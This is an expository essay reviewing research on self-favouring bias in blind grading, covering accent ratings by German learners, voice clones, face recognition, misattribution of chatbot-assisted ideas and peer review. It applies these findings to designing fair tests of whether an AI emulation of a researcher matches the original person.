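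In a very specialised field, the original may be the better checker even if many of the errors are copied. If outsiders can follow so little of the argument that they catch only 20 of the 100 errors in the example, the original still finds more, at 36. With outsiders catching 20%, the original remains the better checker until about 78% of the errors are copied.

Only the original person can say with much authority whether an emulation's answer is what they would have said. But copying one of their mistakes makes the emulation more faithful and less accurate, so the people running the test should ask for separate marks for fidelity and accuracy.

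They can also use both kinds of judge. In the first version of the example, the original catches 36 errors and passes 64, of which 60 are copied beliefs. If the independent judge then checks only the claims the original passed, and still catches 60% of the errors, it will find about 38 more. Together, the two judges catch about 74 of the 100 errors.

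## Language learners who rate their own accent without knowing it is theirs

Many Germans say "sink" for "think" in English, and many of them laugh when another German does it. Mitterer, Eger and Reinisch (2020), in *My English sounds better than yours*, asked whether people keep a foreign accent for years partly because they hear it less in their own speech. In one of the few direct tests of blind self-grading, they had learners grade their own speech without knowing it was theirs, and the learners still favoured it.

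### Disguising a voice

The participants were 24 women, all current or former students of the University of Munich. Each read aloud 60 simple English sentences containing many sounds that Germans find hard, such as "th" and the vowel in "bat". The researchers used software to make every recording sound like a man. On average, it lowered the pitch to 59% of the original and the resonances of the vocal tract to 82%. The pronunciation and rhythm stayed the same, so the recordings kept each woman's accent without sounding like her.

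Four to eight weeks later, the women graded how well each sentence was pronounced, from 1 (well) to 6 (poorly), as in German schools. Each woman heard the 60 sentences in four voices, her own and three other women's, in random order. Three phonetically trained Germans had already ranked all 24 speakers, and every set of four voices included one from each quarter of the ranking. A native speaker of British English rated some of the sentences and largely agreed with the Germans, so the ranking doesn't just reflect how Germans judge English pronunciation.

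The women were good judges of other people's accents. Of the 24, 18 ranked the other three speakers in the same order as the experts, and the remaining six only swapped two adjacent speakers. Three speakers can be ranked in six orders, so if the women had been guessing, only about four would have matched the experts.

### Half a mark

The women gave their own voices an average mark of 2.09 and other women's voices 2.59. Each woman rated all four voices in her set, including her own. Both averages therefore cover the same 24 voices and come from the same 24 raters, so neither better accents nor more lenient raters can explain the difference.

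This design also makes the self-favouring gap easy to calculate. Every voice is one woman's own and a comparison voice for the other three, so the other judges' preferences cancel out over the whole set. On average, the women rated their own voice half a mark higher than the others.

That is about the same as the 0.46 marks that separated each quarter of the ranking from the next when the women rated other people. The table shows what this would look like if the gaps between quarters were equal and everyone favoured herself by the same amount.

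| Speaker's place in the set | Average mark from the others | Mark from herself |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| Second | 2.36 | 1.86 |
| Third | 2.82 | 2.32 |
| Weakest | 3.28 | 2.78 |

Each of the three lower-ranked speakers rates her own accent slightly higher than the others rate the speaker one place above her. Mitterer and colleagues say a learner with an average accent would think hers was better than those of three quarters of the other learners.

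Half a mark is a tenth of the range from 1 to 6, so it equals 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. The invented example at the start had a gap of 1.2 points under blind grading, which now looks like a reasonable guess, at least for accents. The women were skilled at ranking strangers but still showed the bias.

### Did they recognise themselves?

If the women had suspected which voice was theirs, some of the half-mark difference could be a label effect. When the researchers asked at the end, three women said they had recognised themselves. One of them thought all four voices in the final task were hers, so her claim is weak evidence that she recognised her own. Without these three women, the difference was still half a mark.

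People can also partly recognise their own voices. After rating the accents, the women heard some of the sentences again and rated how much each voice sounded like their own, from 1 (a lot) to 6 (not at all). They gave their own disguised voices 2.00 on average and the others 3.25. The disguise evidently left something they could notice, at least once they were asked to listen for it.

A vague suspicion that the voice was their own probably doesn't explain the women's higher marks. In the model of the grade, the label effect is multiplied by how likely the grader thinks it is that the work is theirs. If a woman thought there was a one in ten chance that a voice was hers, the label effect would have to be 5 marks, the entire range of the scale, to raise her grade by half a mark. If suspicion were the cause, the women who heard more of themselves in their own recordings should also have given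 them better marks. There was no sign of this, but 24 women are too few to rule it out.

So most of the half mark probably comes from resemblance. The full effect of resemblance may be larger, because all the speakers were German and the other voices also resembled the rater's to some degree. If their resemblance averaged 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, the full effect would be a whole mark.

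### Does resemblance raise the mark, or the mark the resemblance?

The women also gave better marks to other speakers they thought sounded more like them. In the researchers' statistical model, each one-point increase in perceived similarity went with a mark about 0.27 better. This result is more relevant to emulations than the first, because an emulation's answer is somebody else's work that resembles the original's.

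But the women rated similarity after they had rated the accents. A woman who had decided that a voice had a good accent might then have been more willing to say that it sounded like hers. This would produce the same correlation even if resemblance had no effect on the marks.

There is some evidence that people do this with faces. In *Identifying with the beautiful*, Panagiotopoulou, Crucianelli and colleagues (2021) showed 35 women videos of a stranger's cheek being stroked with a brush while their own cheek was stroked too. When the strokes coincide, people start to feel that the other face is a bit like their own. The women rated statements about this feeling from −3 to 3, and their ratings averaged −0.21 for the attractive stranger's face and −0.61 for the unattractive one's. They mostly rejected the idea that the face was theirs, but less firmly when it was attractive.

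Liking a voice might make a listener think it resembles her own. This could explain the correlation with perceived similarity, but it can't explain why the women favoured their own voices, because the researchers knew who had recorded each sentence before anybody marked it. A woman's own accent is the one most like hers, so that result is good evidence that complete resemblance raises marks. The evidence about partial resemblance is weaker.

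One solution is to measure resemblance without asking the grader. Yanagida, Ijima and Tawara (2023), in *Influence of Personal Traits on Impressions of One's Own Voice*, used software to calculate how similar pairs of voices were, though only to choose which voices each participant would hear. For research answers, outsiders who don't know the grades could judge how close each answer is to the original's published work.

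### Copies of one's own voice

Experimenters can also change how closely a recording resembles the rater's own voice. In one experiment in *One's own and similar voices are more attractive than other voices* (2019), people rated recordings of their own voice, some with the pitch raised or lowered by 20 hertz or the volume by 10 decibels. They found their voice less attractive and less like their own when the pitch was changed than when the volume was changed or the recording was left alone. A preference for voices like one's own would explain this, but a change in pitch might make a voice less pleasant to anyone. Strangers would have to rate the same recordings to rule that out.

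Kuch, Heisler and colleagues (2025), in *Your robot, my voice*, had 50 people talk to a robot head that used three voices, one of which was a clone of the participant's own. Participants had read five sentences aloud beforehand, supposedly to "prepare the interaction", and most didn't recognise the clone until the researchers told them about it. Participants liked the robot better with their own voice than with one chosen to sound different.

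However, the different voice may have suited the robot badly, because it was strongly male or female, usually of the opposite gender to the participant's, while the robot's face was neither clearly male nor clearly female. A voice that other researchers had designed for a robot with the same face did almost as well as the clone, though it wasn't based on the participant. A better design would also have given each participant a clone of another participant's voice, so that each clone was heard by both the person it copied and a stranger.

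*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes an experiment in which 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who were strangers to the speakers, rated the same voices. The strangers tended to rate the clones above the recordings. The people who knew the voices rated the clones no more trustworthy, attractive or competent than the recordings, and sometimes less. They gave higher ratings to clones that they thought sounded more like the real person.

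People might likewise judge a poor emulation of themselves more harshly than a stranger would, because they notice every phrase they would never have used. The resemblance effect would then not rise steadily from 0 to 1, as it does in the model. Resemblance might raise the marks of a very good imitation, while a moderately good one might lose marks for the places where it goes wrong. But people may also have heard a clone as more accurate because they liked it, so the voice experiments don't establish where a penalty would turn into a bonus.

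### Why a familiar accent might sound better

Mitterer and colleagues offer two explanations for the women's marks. One is *mere exposure*, the tendency to like things more after encountering them often. People hear their own accent whenever they speak, so they may come to like it and similar accents. The other is that people understand their own accent more easily and mistake that ease for good pronunciation.

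In *The effect of one's own voice and production skills on word recognition* (2017), Eger and Reinisch predicted that learners would understand accented words better if they had spoken the words themselves. Their later experiment confirmed this. German learners of English heard words such as "bet" and "bat", and identified the intended word more often in their own recordings than in another learner's. But the voices weren't disguised, so the learners may have recognised themselves and allowed for their own pronunciation habits.

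Cheung and Babel (2022) removed most of that problem in *The own-voice benefit for word recognition in early bilinguals*. They used the same kind of disguise with 31 women who had learned both Cantonese and English by the age of six. The women heard single Cantonese words through background noise and chose between two pictures, such as a chicken and a street, whose names differ only in the vowel. They recognized words better in their own voice than in the voices of women who made the vowels about equally distinct. Only nine said they had heard themselves.

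The advantage was small. Cheung and Babel's statistical model implies that a typical listener identified about 84% of other women's words and 87% of her own. The Munich women had a much easier task, with simple sentences and no noise, and they had all read the same 60 sentences aloud, so each knew what the others were trying to say. They almost certainly understood one another, so if comprehension is the explanation, it must be because their own speech took slightly less effort to follow.

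The advantage isn't universal, either. Cheung and Babel cite experiments in which Dutch speakers hearing distorted words in their native language understood a statistically average speaker better than they understood themselves. People can also understand an accent well without thinking it correct. Mitterer and colleagues give the example that viewers get used to Daffy Duck's lisp without coming to regard it as standard English.

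Mere exposure also has difficulties as an explanation, because familiarity evidently doesn't always make people like a voice. In Yanagida and colleagues' study, 162 Japanese adults rated their own voices as much more familiar than other people's (4.61 versus 3.50 on a seven-point scale), but no more attractive. Those who listened to recordings of themselves at least once a week did rate their own voices more favourably, as mere exposure would predict, but people who like their voice may also be more willing to record it.

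Another possibility, close to the shared blind spot, is that a learner's own speech has shaped her idea of how English should sound, which she uses to judge what she hears. If "sink" sounds to her like an acceptable "think", she will miss the mistake in anyone's recording, including her own. Mitterer and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why some learners improve more by listening to a corrected version of their own voice than by listening to a native speaker.

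If this is right, a woman should be lenient about the errors she makes herself and as strict as anyone else about the rest. Mere exposure would instead make her more generous to every sentence in a familiar accent, including those without errors. Comparing the women's marks sentence by sentence might distinguish the two explanations, but Mitterer and colleagues analysed the accents as a whole.

An emulation could benefit in all of these ways. The original has read thousands of sentences in their own style, can easily follow an argument written in it, and may share the emulation's idea of what a finished argument looks like. The same might be true of a colleague who has edited the original's papers for ten years. Mitterer and colleagues cite studies in which listeners judged an accent less harshly after hearing a lot of it, so using such a colleague as the independent judge could make the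 self-favouring gap look smaller than it is.

Authors read what they meant into their own unclear sentences. This can't have affected the accent experiment, because all 24 women knew all the sentences, so none of them had an advantage in understanding her own recording. People who grade their own answers usually will have that advantage, so their bias towards those answers could be larger.

### Favouring oneself but not a friend

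Other researchers have found the same kind of bias when people rate how attractive voices are. In Hughes and Harrison's *I like my voice better* (2013), 80 men and women rated a series of voices without being told that their own was among them. According to Newswise's *Hate the Sound of Your Voice*, the recordings were of people counting from one to ten, and three were the participant's own. People rated their own voices as more attractive than others did, and more attractive than other people's voices.

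The result surprised Hughes, since many people say they dislike recordings of their own voice. It is less convincing as a test of blind grading than the Munich experiment, because the researchers only believed that most participants hadn't recognised themselves. Nobody had disguised the voices, and people are good at recognising their own.

A later experiment added friends' voices, which helps separate liking oneself from liking what is familiar. People favoured their own voice whether or not they recognised it, but favoured a friend's voice only if they recognised it. This suggests that familiarity alone doesn't explain why they favoured their own unrecognised voice. People who associated themselves more strongly with positive things also favoured their own voice more, but not their friend's. People's good opinion of themselves may therefore affect how they rate a voice even when they don't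 know it is theirs.

Familiarity could still be part of the explanation, since people have heard themselves speak far more often than any friend. The attractiveness of a voice is also a more personal matter than the correct pronunciation of a "th", so how much people like themselves in general may affect their ratings of attractiveness more than their marks for accuracy.

The idea is much older than these experiments. *Unrecognized self-judgments, experiments related to the "Wolff-phenomenon"* (Wippler-De Bruin, 1972) reviewed research on people who judged samples of handwriting and other personal products without recognising their own. They tended to describe the unrecognised author favourably. Wolff, who discovered this, thought the judgments expressed unconscious wishes. Huntley later attributed them to a need for self-esteem that can operate unconsciously. The third explanation was that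 one's own handwriting feels reassuringly familiar among strangers' samples. These people were judging character from handwriting, so their judgments don't show that a writer would overrate an unsigned argument.

The evidence on who is most prone to this bias is inconsistent. Wippler-De Bruin expected a simple relationship with extraversion in her handwriting experiments but didn't find one. Yanagida and colleagues found that the least outgoing people rated their own voices less favourably. But they looked at 52 traits, divided people into high and low scorers in several ways, and reported the largest differences, some of which could easily be due to chance.

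### When people know the work is theirs

Huntley thought that people rate their own work most generously when they half recognise it, and more moderately when they fully recognise it because they don't want to seem conceited. If so, the label effect would be negative, meaning that people would favour themselves more when the name is hidden.

Language learners can be modest about their accents when asked openly. *Portraying accent stereotyping by second language speakers* reports that many Chinese learners of English lacked confidence in their accent. It also cites evidence that Japanese learners considered Japanese-accented English inferior to Malaysian- or Korean-accented English. These opinions are about a whole group's accent, and nobody has compared them with blind marks from the same people. But they make it risky to assume that the Munich women would have given themselves even better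 marks if they had known which voice was theirs.

Modesty might also explain why the Japanese adults didn't find their own voices more attractive. The researchers didn't disguise the voices, and they also asked participants how similar each voice was to their own, which must have made some of them listen for it. Yanagida and colleagues suggest a cultural explanation instead, since earlier studies had found higher self-esteem in the United States and China than in Japan. Their study was the largest of these voice studies, so the bias may not appear everywhere. But each participant rated their own voice only once, on a single sentence, whereas the Munich women marked 60.

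In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, people who rated recordings and clones tended to prefer their friend's voice to their own. A test designer therefore can't assume the label effect is positive for every original.

Names may also matter less when the material itself is very familiar. In an experiment in *Listen to yourself! Prioritization of self‐associated and own voice cues*, people learned to connect three voices, one of which was their own, with the labels "self", "friend" and "stranger". They then judged whether a voice matched the label on the screen. They were more accurate with their own voice even when its label was "stranger" and another voice had the label "self". Accuracy isn't the same as a favourable opinion, but the result shows that people can still treat their own voice differently when it has someone else's label.

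### Essays and ideas

Blind self-grading seems to be much rarer with written work than with voices. Bratkovich, in *Assessment and Feedback*, studied students who wrote practice essays for an English exam. Their classmates and teacher assessed the essays without knowing who had written them, but the students knew when they were assessing their own. Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2025), in *Performance-Feedback*, ran an online experiment in which people also wrote an essay and then knowingly assessed their own performance.

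One reason may be that essays are difficult to disguise. Software can lower the pitch of a voice without changing the accent, but rewording an essay may change its quality. People are less likely to recognize their own essay after a long delay or among many similar ones. The experiments that presented people's own arguments to them as someone else's came close to blind self-grading, but about half of the participants said they had noticed the trick.

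People testing an emulation could have a language model rewrite every answer in the same plain style, then ask outside judges whether the rewriting had changed the quality. This would hide the original's favourite phrases and might remove any bias that depends on them. But the assumptions, examples and order of argument would remain, as the accents did in Munich, so the original could still prefer answers that reflect their own way of thinking.

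## Guessing which face or text is one's own

Graders can still guess whose work they are grading when the author's name is hidden. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people whether they had written sentences from a week earlier alone or with a chatbot. The participants were right 72.8% of the time. Wrong guesses would mostly add noise to the grades if they were random, but they would do more harm if people tended to claim the better work as their own.

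### Picking one's own face

The best-known evidence that people guess in their own favour comes from faces. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2008), Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch photographed people and blended each photo with attractive and unattractive composite faces, making some versions better looking than the real photo and some worse. When participants looked for their own face in a line-up, they tended to pick a flattering version. They also found a flattering version faster, which suggests that they weren't just boasting, because people usually recognise something sooner when it matches what they remember.

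Epley says in University of Chicago Magazine's *Face-off* that he used faces because a photo gives an objective record of what someone looks like. A man's claim to be an above-average driver, by contrast, is hard to disprove.

Participants also picked flattering versions of a friend's face, but not of a research assistant's whom they barely knew. A close colleague who tried to pick out the original's answer might therefore make the same mistake. The bias was stronger in people who scored high on indirect tests of self-esteem, but it was unrelated to how highly people said they thought of themselves, so screening originals with a questionnaire probably wouldn't help here either. *‘Magic cosmetic fillers’*, a later paper on self-recognition, describes the mechanism as not fully understood.

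Keller and Walker (2019), in *Beyond attractiveness*, extended this work from looks to impressions of personality. Wen and Kawabata (2014) suspected that people think they photograph badly because they remember their face as more beautiful than it is, and tested this by enlarging or shrinking the eyes in photos of students who knew one another. According to Ayase, Mori and Kato (2023), in *Eye size recognition of self and others among people with self-face dissatisfaction*, earlier studies had shown that people recognise their own eyes as larger than they are. But among the 32 students they tested, those who were more dissatisfied with their face tended to remember their eyes as smaller. An original who dislikes their own writing might likewise claim the clumsier of two answers as theirs.

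After comparing themselves with attractive people, people also pick a less attractive version of their face as the real one, even with a mirror available. Similarly, someone who has just read several excellent answers by strangers might be slower to claim a good answer as their own.

A good emulation's answer somewhat resembles the flattering blends, since it mixes the original person's ideas with the fluency of a model trained on a vast amount of other people's writing. But unlike someone looking at a photo, a researcher may remember having used a particular example. Flattering guesses should therefore be most common where memory is weakest, as with answers written long ago or reworded by a machine. Precautions that prevent correct guesses could thus make flattering ones more likely.

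### Machine drafts edited to sound like oneself

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to produce short texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Participants wrote some of these alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted to include, a language model wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it to reflect their own style.

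Participants rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as about equally representative of their style, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. They rated the unedited drafts clearly lower, so they weren't approving of everything.

Baumler and colleagues also measured style with LUAR, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it to give similar lists to texts by the same author, even when the subjects differ. To check that it worked on these participants' writing, the researchers gave it one text and 81 possible matches, one of which was by the same person. It ranked the right match first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

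On the tasks where participants cared most about style, editing raised a draft's similarity to their unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56, where 1 is identical, and lowered its similarity to machine-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited drafts were still much closer to the machine's style than to the person's. Participants deleted only 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts, even though em dashes are a well-known sign of machine writing.

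Baumler and colleagues warn that LUAR may capture features that people don't consider part of their personal style. Participants' ratings correlated with it at only 0.24, which could mean that they missed traces of machine writing or that they judged style by other features. LUAR also relied on just two unaided texts per person, written for different tasks, so it may have underestimated how well the editing worked.

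The ratings also have problems. The researchers had promised a bonus for keeping a consistent style, which gave participants a reason to say that the edited drafts sounded like them. Participants had also worked on the drafts, so the IKEA effect may have made them feel more like their own. And they always knew which texts had begun as machine drafts. The experiment measured whether a text felt like the participant's own writing, which should influence a guess about who wrote it but isn't the same as one.

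People seem to notice when they have left most of the writing to a machine. In a study by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. About half of those 55 used it heavily. Compared with people who had no chatbot, the heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the results. Their essays were also more likely to take a neutral position, so the chatbot may have changed what they argued as well as how they worded it.

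The instructions may explain why these people noticed a loss of voice and Baumler's participants didn't. Baumler and colleagues told participants to edit for personal style, while Abdulhai and colleagues let theirs use the chatbot however they liked. The heavy users had also chosen to rely on it, and may already have cared less about their voice.

Satisfaction is closer to a grade than a sense of voice is. The heavy users knew the essay didn't sound like them, and apparently didn't think less of it for that. An original might likewise recognise that an emulation's answer isn't theirs and still give it a high mark. But the heavy users were submitting the essay as their own, so they may have been giving themselves some of the credit.

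### Claiming ideas after working on them

In the study by Zindulka and colleagues, participants came up with short ideas and then wrote a sentence about each one. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they saw the sentences and tried to remember where the ideas had come from.

| Source of the idea | How they wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
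| Own | Alone | 92.4% |
| Own | With the chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Alone | 37.7% |
| Chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% |

When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they credited themselves with the idea 62% of the time, whereas random guessing would have been wrong half the time. They also credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had helped with the sentence. They apparently judged the source of an idea partly by who had worded it. If a tester has a language model rewrite every answer in the same plain style, the original writer loses that clue and may make both mistakes more often.

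Participants also claimed sentences they had never seen. When a new sentence was about a problem they had worked on, they said they remembered working on it 39% of the time. The researchers had made these sentences distinctive, so people could even more easily mistake an emulation's answer to the same question for their own.

Improving somebody else's idea has a similar effect. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had students in groups of four take turns inventing uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Each student then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas. A week later, the students tried to list only the ideas they had thought of themselves. Of about 12 ideas by other people, they listed an average of 1.4 as their own if they had improved them, and 0.3 if they had done nothing with them. It made no difference whether they had improved the ideas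 for their own use or for an older person's.

In earlier experiments by the same team, people still made these mistakes when offered money to avoid them, and they made them more often after a longer delay. If a test designer waits several months so that the original will forget their own answers, the wait could also make the original more likely to remember the emulation's ideas as their own if they have corrected some of its drafts.

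Perfect and Stark also describe a result that counts against the view that people simply claim the best work. They told students that judges had rated some ideas excellent and others only satisfactory, though the ratings were arbitrary. The ratings didn't affect which ideas students later claimed, but the number of improvements did. However, students could hear that a judge liked an idea without finding it good themselves. They also had to recall the ideas, whereas the people choosing faces, like an original grading answers, had the options in front of them.

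### How a guess undoes the blinding

In the invented example, when the original thought the two familiar answers equally likely to be theirs, both gained a point, so the difference between them stayed the same. A guess that leans towards one answer changes that difference:

*emulation's lead over own answer = 0.7 + 2 × (probability given to the emulation's answer − probability given to own answer)*

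The 0.7 is the emulation's lead under blind grading when the grader makes no guess, and the 2 is the label effect. The table compares a guess that tends to be correct with one that tends to favour the better answer.

| Original's guess | Own answer | Emulation's | Stranger's | Emulation's lead over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| 80% own, 20% emulation's | 9.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 | −0.5 |
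| 20% own, 80% emulation's | 7.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 |

The emulation's answer is actually 1 point better than the original's. If the original usually guesses correctly which answer is theirs, their own answer still scores higher, much as it would with names shown. If they usually mistake the emulation's answer for their own, it gets most of the bonus meant for their own work, and its lead is almost twice what it should be.

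The people running the test could easily misread this last result. The original marked their own answer far below the emulation's without knowing which was which, so they look impartial. The emulation's answer also scored 2 points above the stranger's, although the stranger's is really half a point better.

How often this would happen is uncertain. The Munich women favoured their own accents but showed little sign of having recognised themselves, so a grade can be biased without any guessing. But a researcher who half remembers an argument could be much surer than those women of having recognised their own work, and a polished version of the argument may be the one that feels familiar.

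### What recorded guesses can correct

Testers can ask the original, after all the grading is finished, how likely it is that they wrote each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Asking earlier would encourage the original to look for their own work while grading. If the testers have already estimated the label effect by randomly changing the names on other answers, they can then remove it:

*corrected grade = grade − label effect × stated probability*

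In the last row of the table, the emulation's grade becomes 9.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 8.2, and the original's own becomes 7.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 7.5. These are the grades the original would have given without guessing.

Originals will probably be too confident in their guesses. Zindulka and colleagues' participants overestimated their accuracy by about 12% for the ideas and 6% for the sentences. Overconfidence doesn't invalidate the correction, because the label effect depends on what the grader believes, true or not. A bigger problem is that the original may be surer at the end than they were while grading, which would make the correction too large.

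Estimating the label effect from people's guesses would be a mistake. If people claim the answers they think are best, those answers will have higher grades even if claiming them adds nothing. Comparing the grades with those of outside judges helps a little, but someone who sincerely likes an answer more than the judges do may claim it for that reason.

Testers could also leave the original's own answer out of some sets, after warning them that it might be missing. Any answer the original claims as their own in those sets must be someone else's. If they claim the emulation's answers more often than strangers' answers, the emulation is passing for them. If they mostly claim the answers that outside judges rate highest, that would suggest they are picking flattering answers, as people do when picking out their own face.

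Even a perfect record of guesses can't correct for resemblance. In the example, the corrected grades still put the emulation's answer ahead of the stranger's, 8.2 to 7.8. *Is Beauty in the Face of the Beholder?* describes a similar bias in people who judged altered pictures of their partner's face. Their favourite version contained 22% of their own face, and they preferred it to a version blended with a typical face of the partner's sex, which other people found more attractive. The figures can't be applied to research answers, because attraction to a partner may work differently from grading and versions with 33% of the person's own face were among the least popular. But these people couldn't detect their own face in the pictures, so recording their guesses wouldn't have allowed the testers to correct for the bias.

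## Reviewers who judge anonymous work close to their own

The Munich learners favoured an accent because it was like their own, but people may not judge arguments the way they judge accents. Peer review is a better test of whether people favour research like their own, because reviewers regularly judge other people's work on subjects close to theirs. Some reviewers favour such work and others mark it down, depending in large part on what makes the work close.

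### Better informed and more biased

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of working scientists to judge grant applications. One reviewer wrote that a panel member who specialises in neurotoxicology may think that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." But a neurotoxicologist is also the best person to judge neurotoxicology. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to measure both reviewers' favouritism towards their own field and their knowledge of it.

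In a 2013 draft of the paper, Li studied 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Each panel has permanent members, who serve for four years and do most of the initial scoring, and temporary members, who have similar publication records but less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. She kept the total number of reviewers the same because good scientists are cited more, so applicants with more close reviewers might also be better scientists.

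Li also needed a measure of quality that worked for rejected applications. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already, so she found the papers they published on the proposed topic within a year of the meeting and counted the citations those papers later received. She could then separate bias from knowledge with an equation, which in simplified form is:

*chance of funding = baseline + bias × closeness + (sensitivity + extra insight × closeness) × quality*

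A panel's bias is above zero if it favours work close to its members' own whatever the quality, and its extra insight is above zero if it understands such work better, because its decisions then match quality better than they do for other work.

About 21% of applications got funding. Bias raised an applicant's chance by 0.5 percentage points for each extra close permanent reviewer, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. Quality worth another 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 percentage points for applicants with at least one close permanent reviewer, compared with 0.67 points for those with none.

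Reviewers' knowledge of work close to their own improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Li estimated that if panels had treated close applicants like any others, the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3% for the published version.

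Citations may exaggerate how well the panels judged. If a field shares a reviewer's misplaced enthusiasm, it will cite the work that the reviewer favoured, and some of the favouritism will look like insight. The panels also knew the applicants' names. NIH rules excluded co-authors and colleagues, but a reviewer could still have favoured a person they admired, so Li's result doesn't show that reviewers would favour the same work if it were anonymous.

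### Work that cites the reviewer

In *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) examined whether reviewers give higher scores to anonymous papers that cite them. They studied papers at two conferences, ICML 2020 and EC 2021 (economics and computation). To control for paper quality, they included only papers that had both a cited and an uncited reviewer.

Cited reviewers might also know the subject better or have been keener to review the paper, so the team adjusted for expertise, preference and seniority. At ICML, they included the overlap between the paper's text and the reviewer's own publications in the adjustment, so a shared topic probably doesn't explain the result. Reviewers can fairly mark down a paper for ignoring their relevant work. The team removed the few papers where they found this had happened from all but the larger of two ICML analyses.

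At EC, a citation of the reviewer's work raised the reviewer's score by 0.23 on a five-point scale. At ICML, it raised the score by 0.16 on a six-point scale in the larger analysis, and by 0.42 in one that matched reviewers more closely but covered only 60 papers. On a scale from 0 to 10, these effects would be about 0.3 to 0.8 points, somewhat less than the 1 point by which the Munich women favoured their own accents.

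The citations weren't assigned at random, so cited reviewers may have differed from the others in ways the team couldn't measure. More recent evidence suggests that citing a reviewer doesn't always help a paper. Barnett (2025), in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, analysed 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every version of an article along with its reviews. Reviewers cited in the first version approved it 46% of the time, compared with 51% for uncited reviewers, a difference that could be due to chance. In later versions, cited reviewers approved 60% of the time and uncited reviewers 48%.

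Barnett then looked at 441 reviews by people who weren't cited in an article's first version and who cited their own work in their review. When the authors added a citation to the reviewer, 92% of the reviewers approved the second version, compared with 76% when they didn't. Some of these reviewers may have been right that the article needed the citation, but the pattern looks more like reviewers trading approval for citations than favoring work similar to their own.

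An original can't gain citations by favoring an emulation's answer, because citations in a private test don't add to anyone's citation count. The original might still like an answer because it builds on their ideas. The conference results are consistent with that preference, but they can't distinguish it from the wish to be cited.

### Closer experts who gave lower scores

The best-designed study, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), found that evaluators gave lower scores to work closer to their own. The team took over the first stage of a real grant competition at an American medical school, for which researchers submitted 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. They recruited 142 evaluators, some of whom worked on those diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely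 impact. Evaluators didn't know who the applicants or the other evaluators were, and applicants didn't know who the evaluators were.

A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team ranked every pair of evaluator and proposal by how closely these matched the keywords of the evaluator's publications. After adjusting for differences between proposals and for how generous each evaluator was, the team found that the most distant evaluators gave scores about 0.9 points higher than the closest. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness itself probably caused the lower scores.

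Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators' scores fell steadily the closer a proposal was to their own work. Novelty made no difference to this pattern, and nearly all the evaluators behaved in the same way. The researchers considered several explanations. Loyalty to one's own field would have raised the scores of close proposals. Rivalry would have lowered them, but it should have mattered most for proposals that were very close, or both close and new. More guessing by distant evaluators should have made their scores more scattered, but they weren't.

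Their preferred explanation is that experts notice more, and most of what they notice is bad. Anyone in medicine can see why a better treatment for diabetes would be valuable, but only a specialist can see that the proposed drug breaks down before it reaches the pancreas. Specialists see the same merits as outsiders but many more of the faults, so they give lower scores without any ill will.

This is plausible, but the team inferred it from the pattern of scores. They had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they couldn't check whether the specialists' lower scores were more accurate. Specialists may also criticise out of habit. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) points out that scientific training encourages people to look for flaws, and that reviewers may worry about seeming too lenient.

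Evaluators in the grant competition also gave lower scores to the most unusual proposals, those with the most pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that experts misunderstand ideas that don't fit what they know, though they couldn't rule out that unusual proposals are worse on average. If experts do misunderstand such ideas, a stranger may lose marks for an unorthodox answer, while an emulation would keep those marks by repeating the original's established ideas.

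Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, examined 1,450 reviews of grant applications in which the reviewers knew who the applicants were. Reviewers who rated their own expertise higher still tended to give harsher scores, so hiding the names isn't what made the specialists in the experiment severe. The grant reviewers weren't randomly assigned, and almost all of them considered themselves experts, but their scores follow the same pattern.

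### Ideas built from the rater's own papers

Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, came closer to the emulation test by asking 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, to rate ideas that an AI system had based on their own publications. For each leader, GPT-4 wrote 48 proposals for joint projects, each combining their recent work with that of another researcher at the society, whose name was hidden. The leaders rated 4,451 proposals from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting).

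Reviewers often gave low ratings to proposals that used their own work. The average rating was 2.40, and the most common was 1. About a quarter of the proposals got a 4 or 5.

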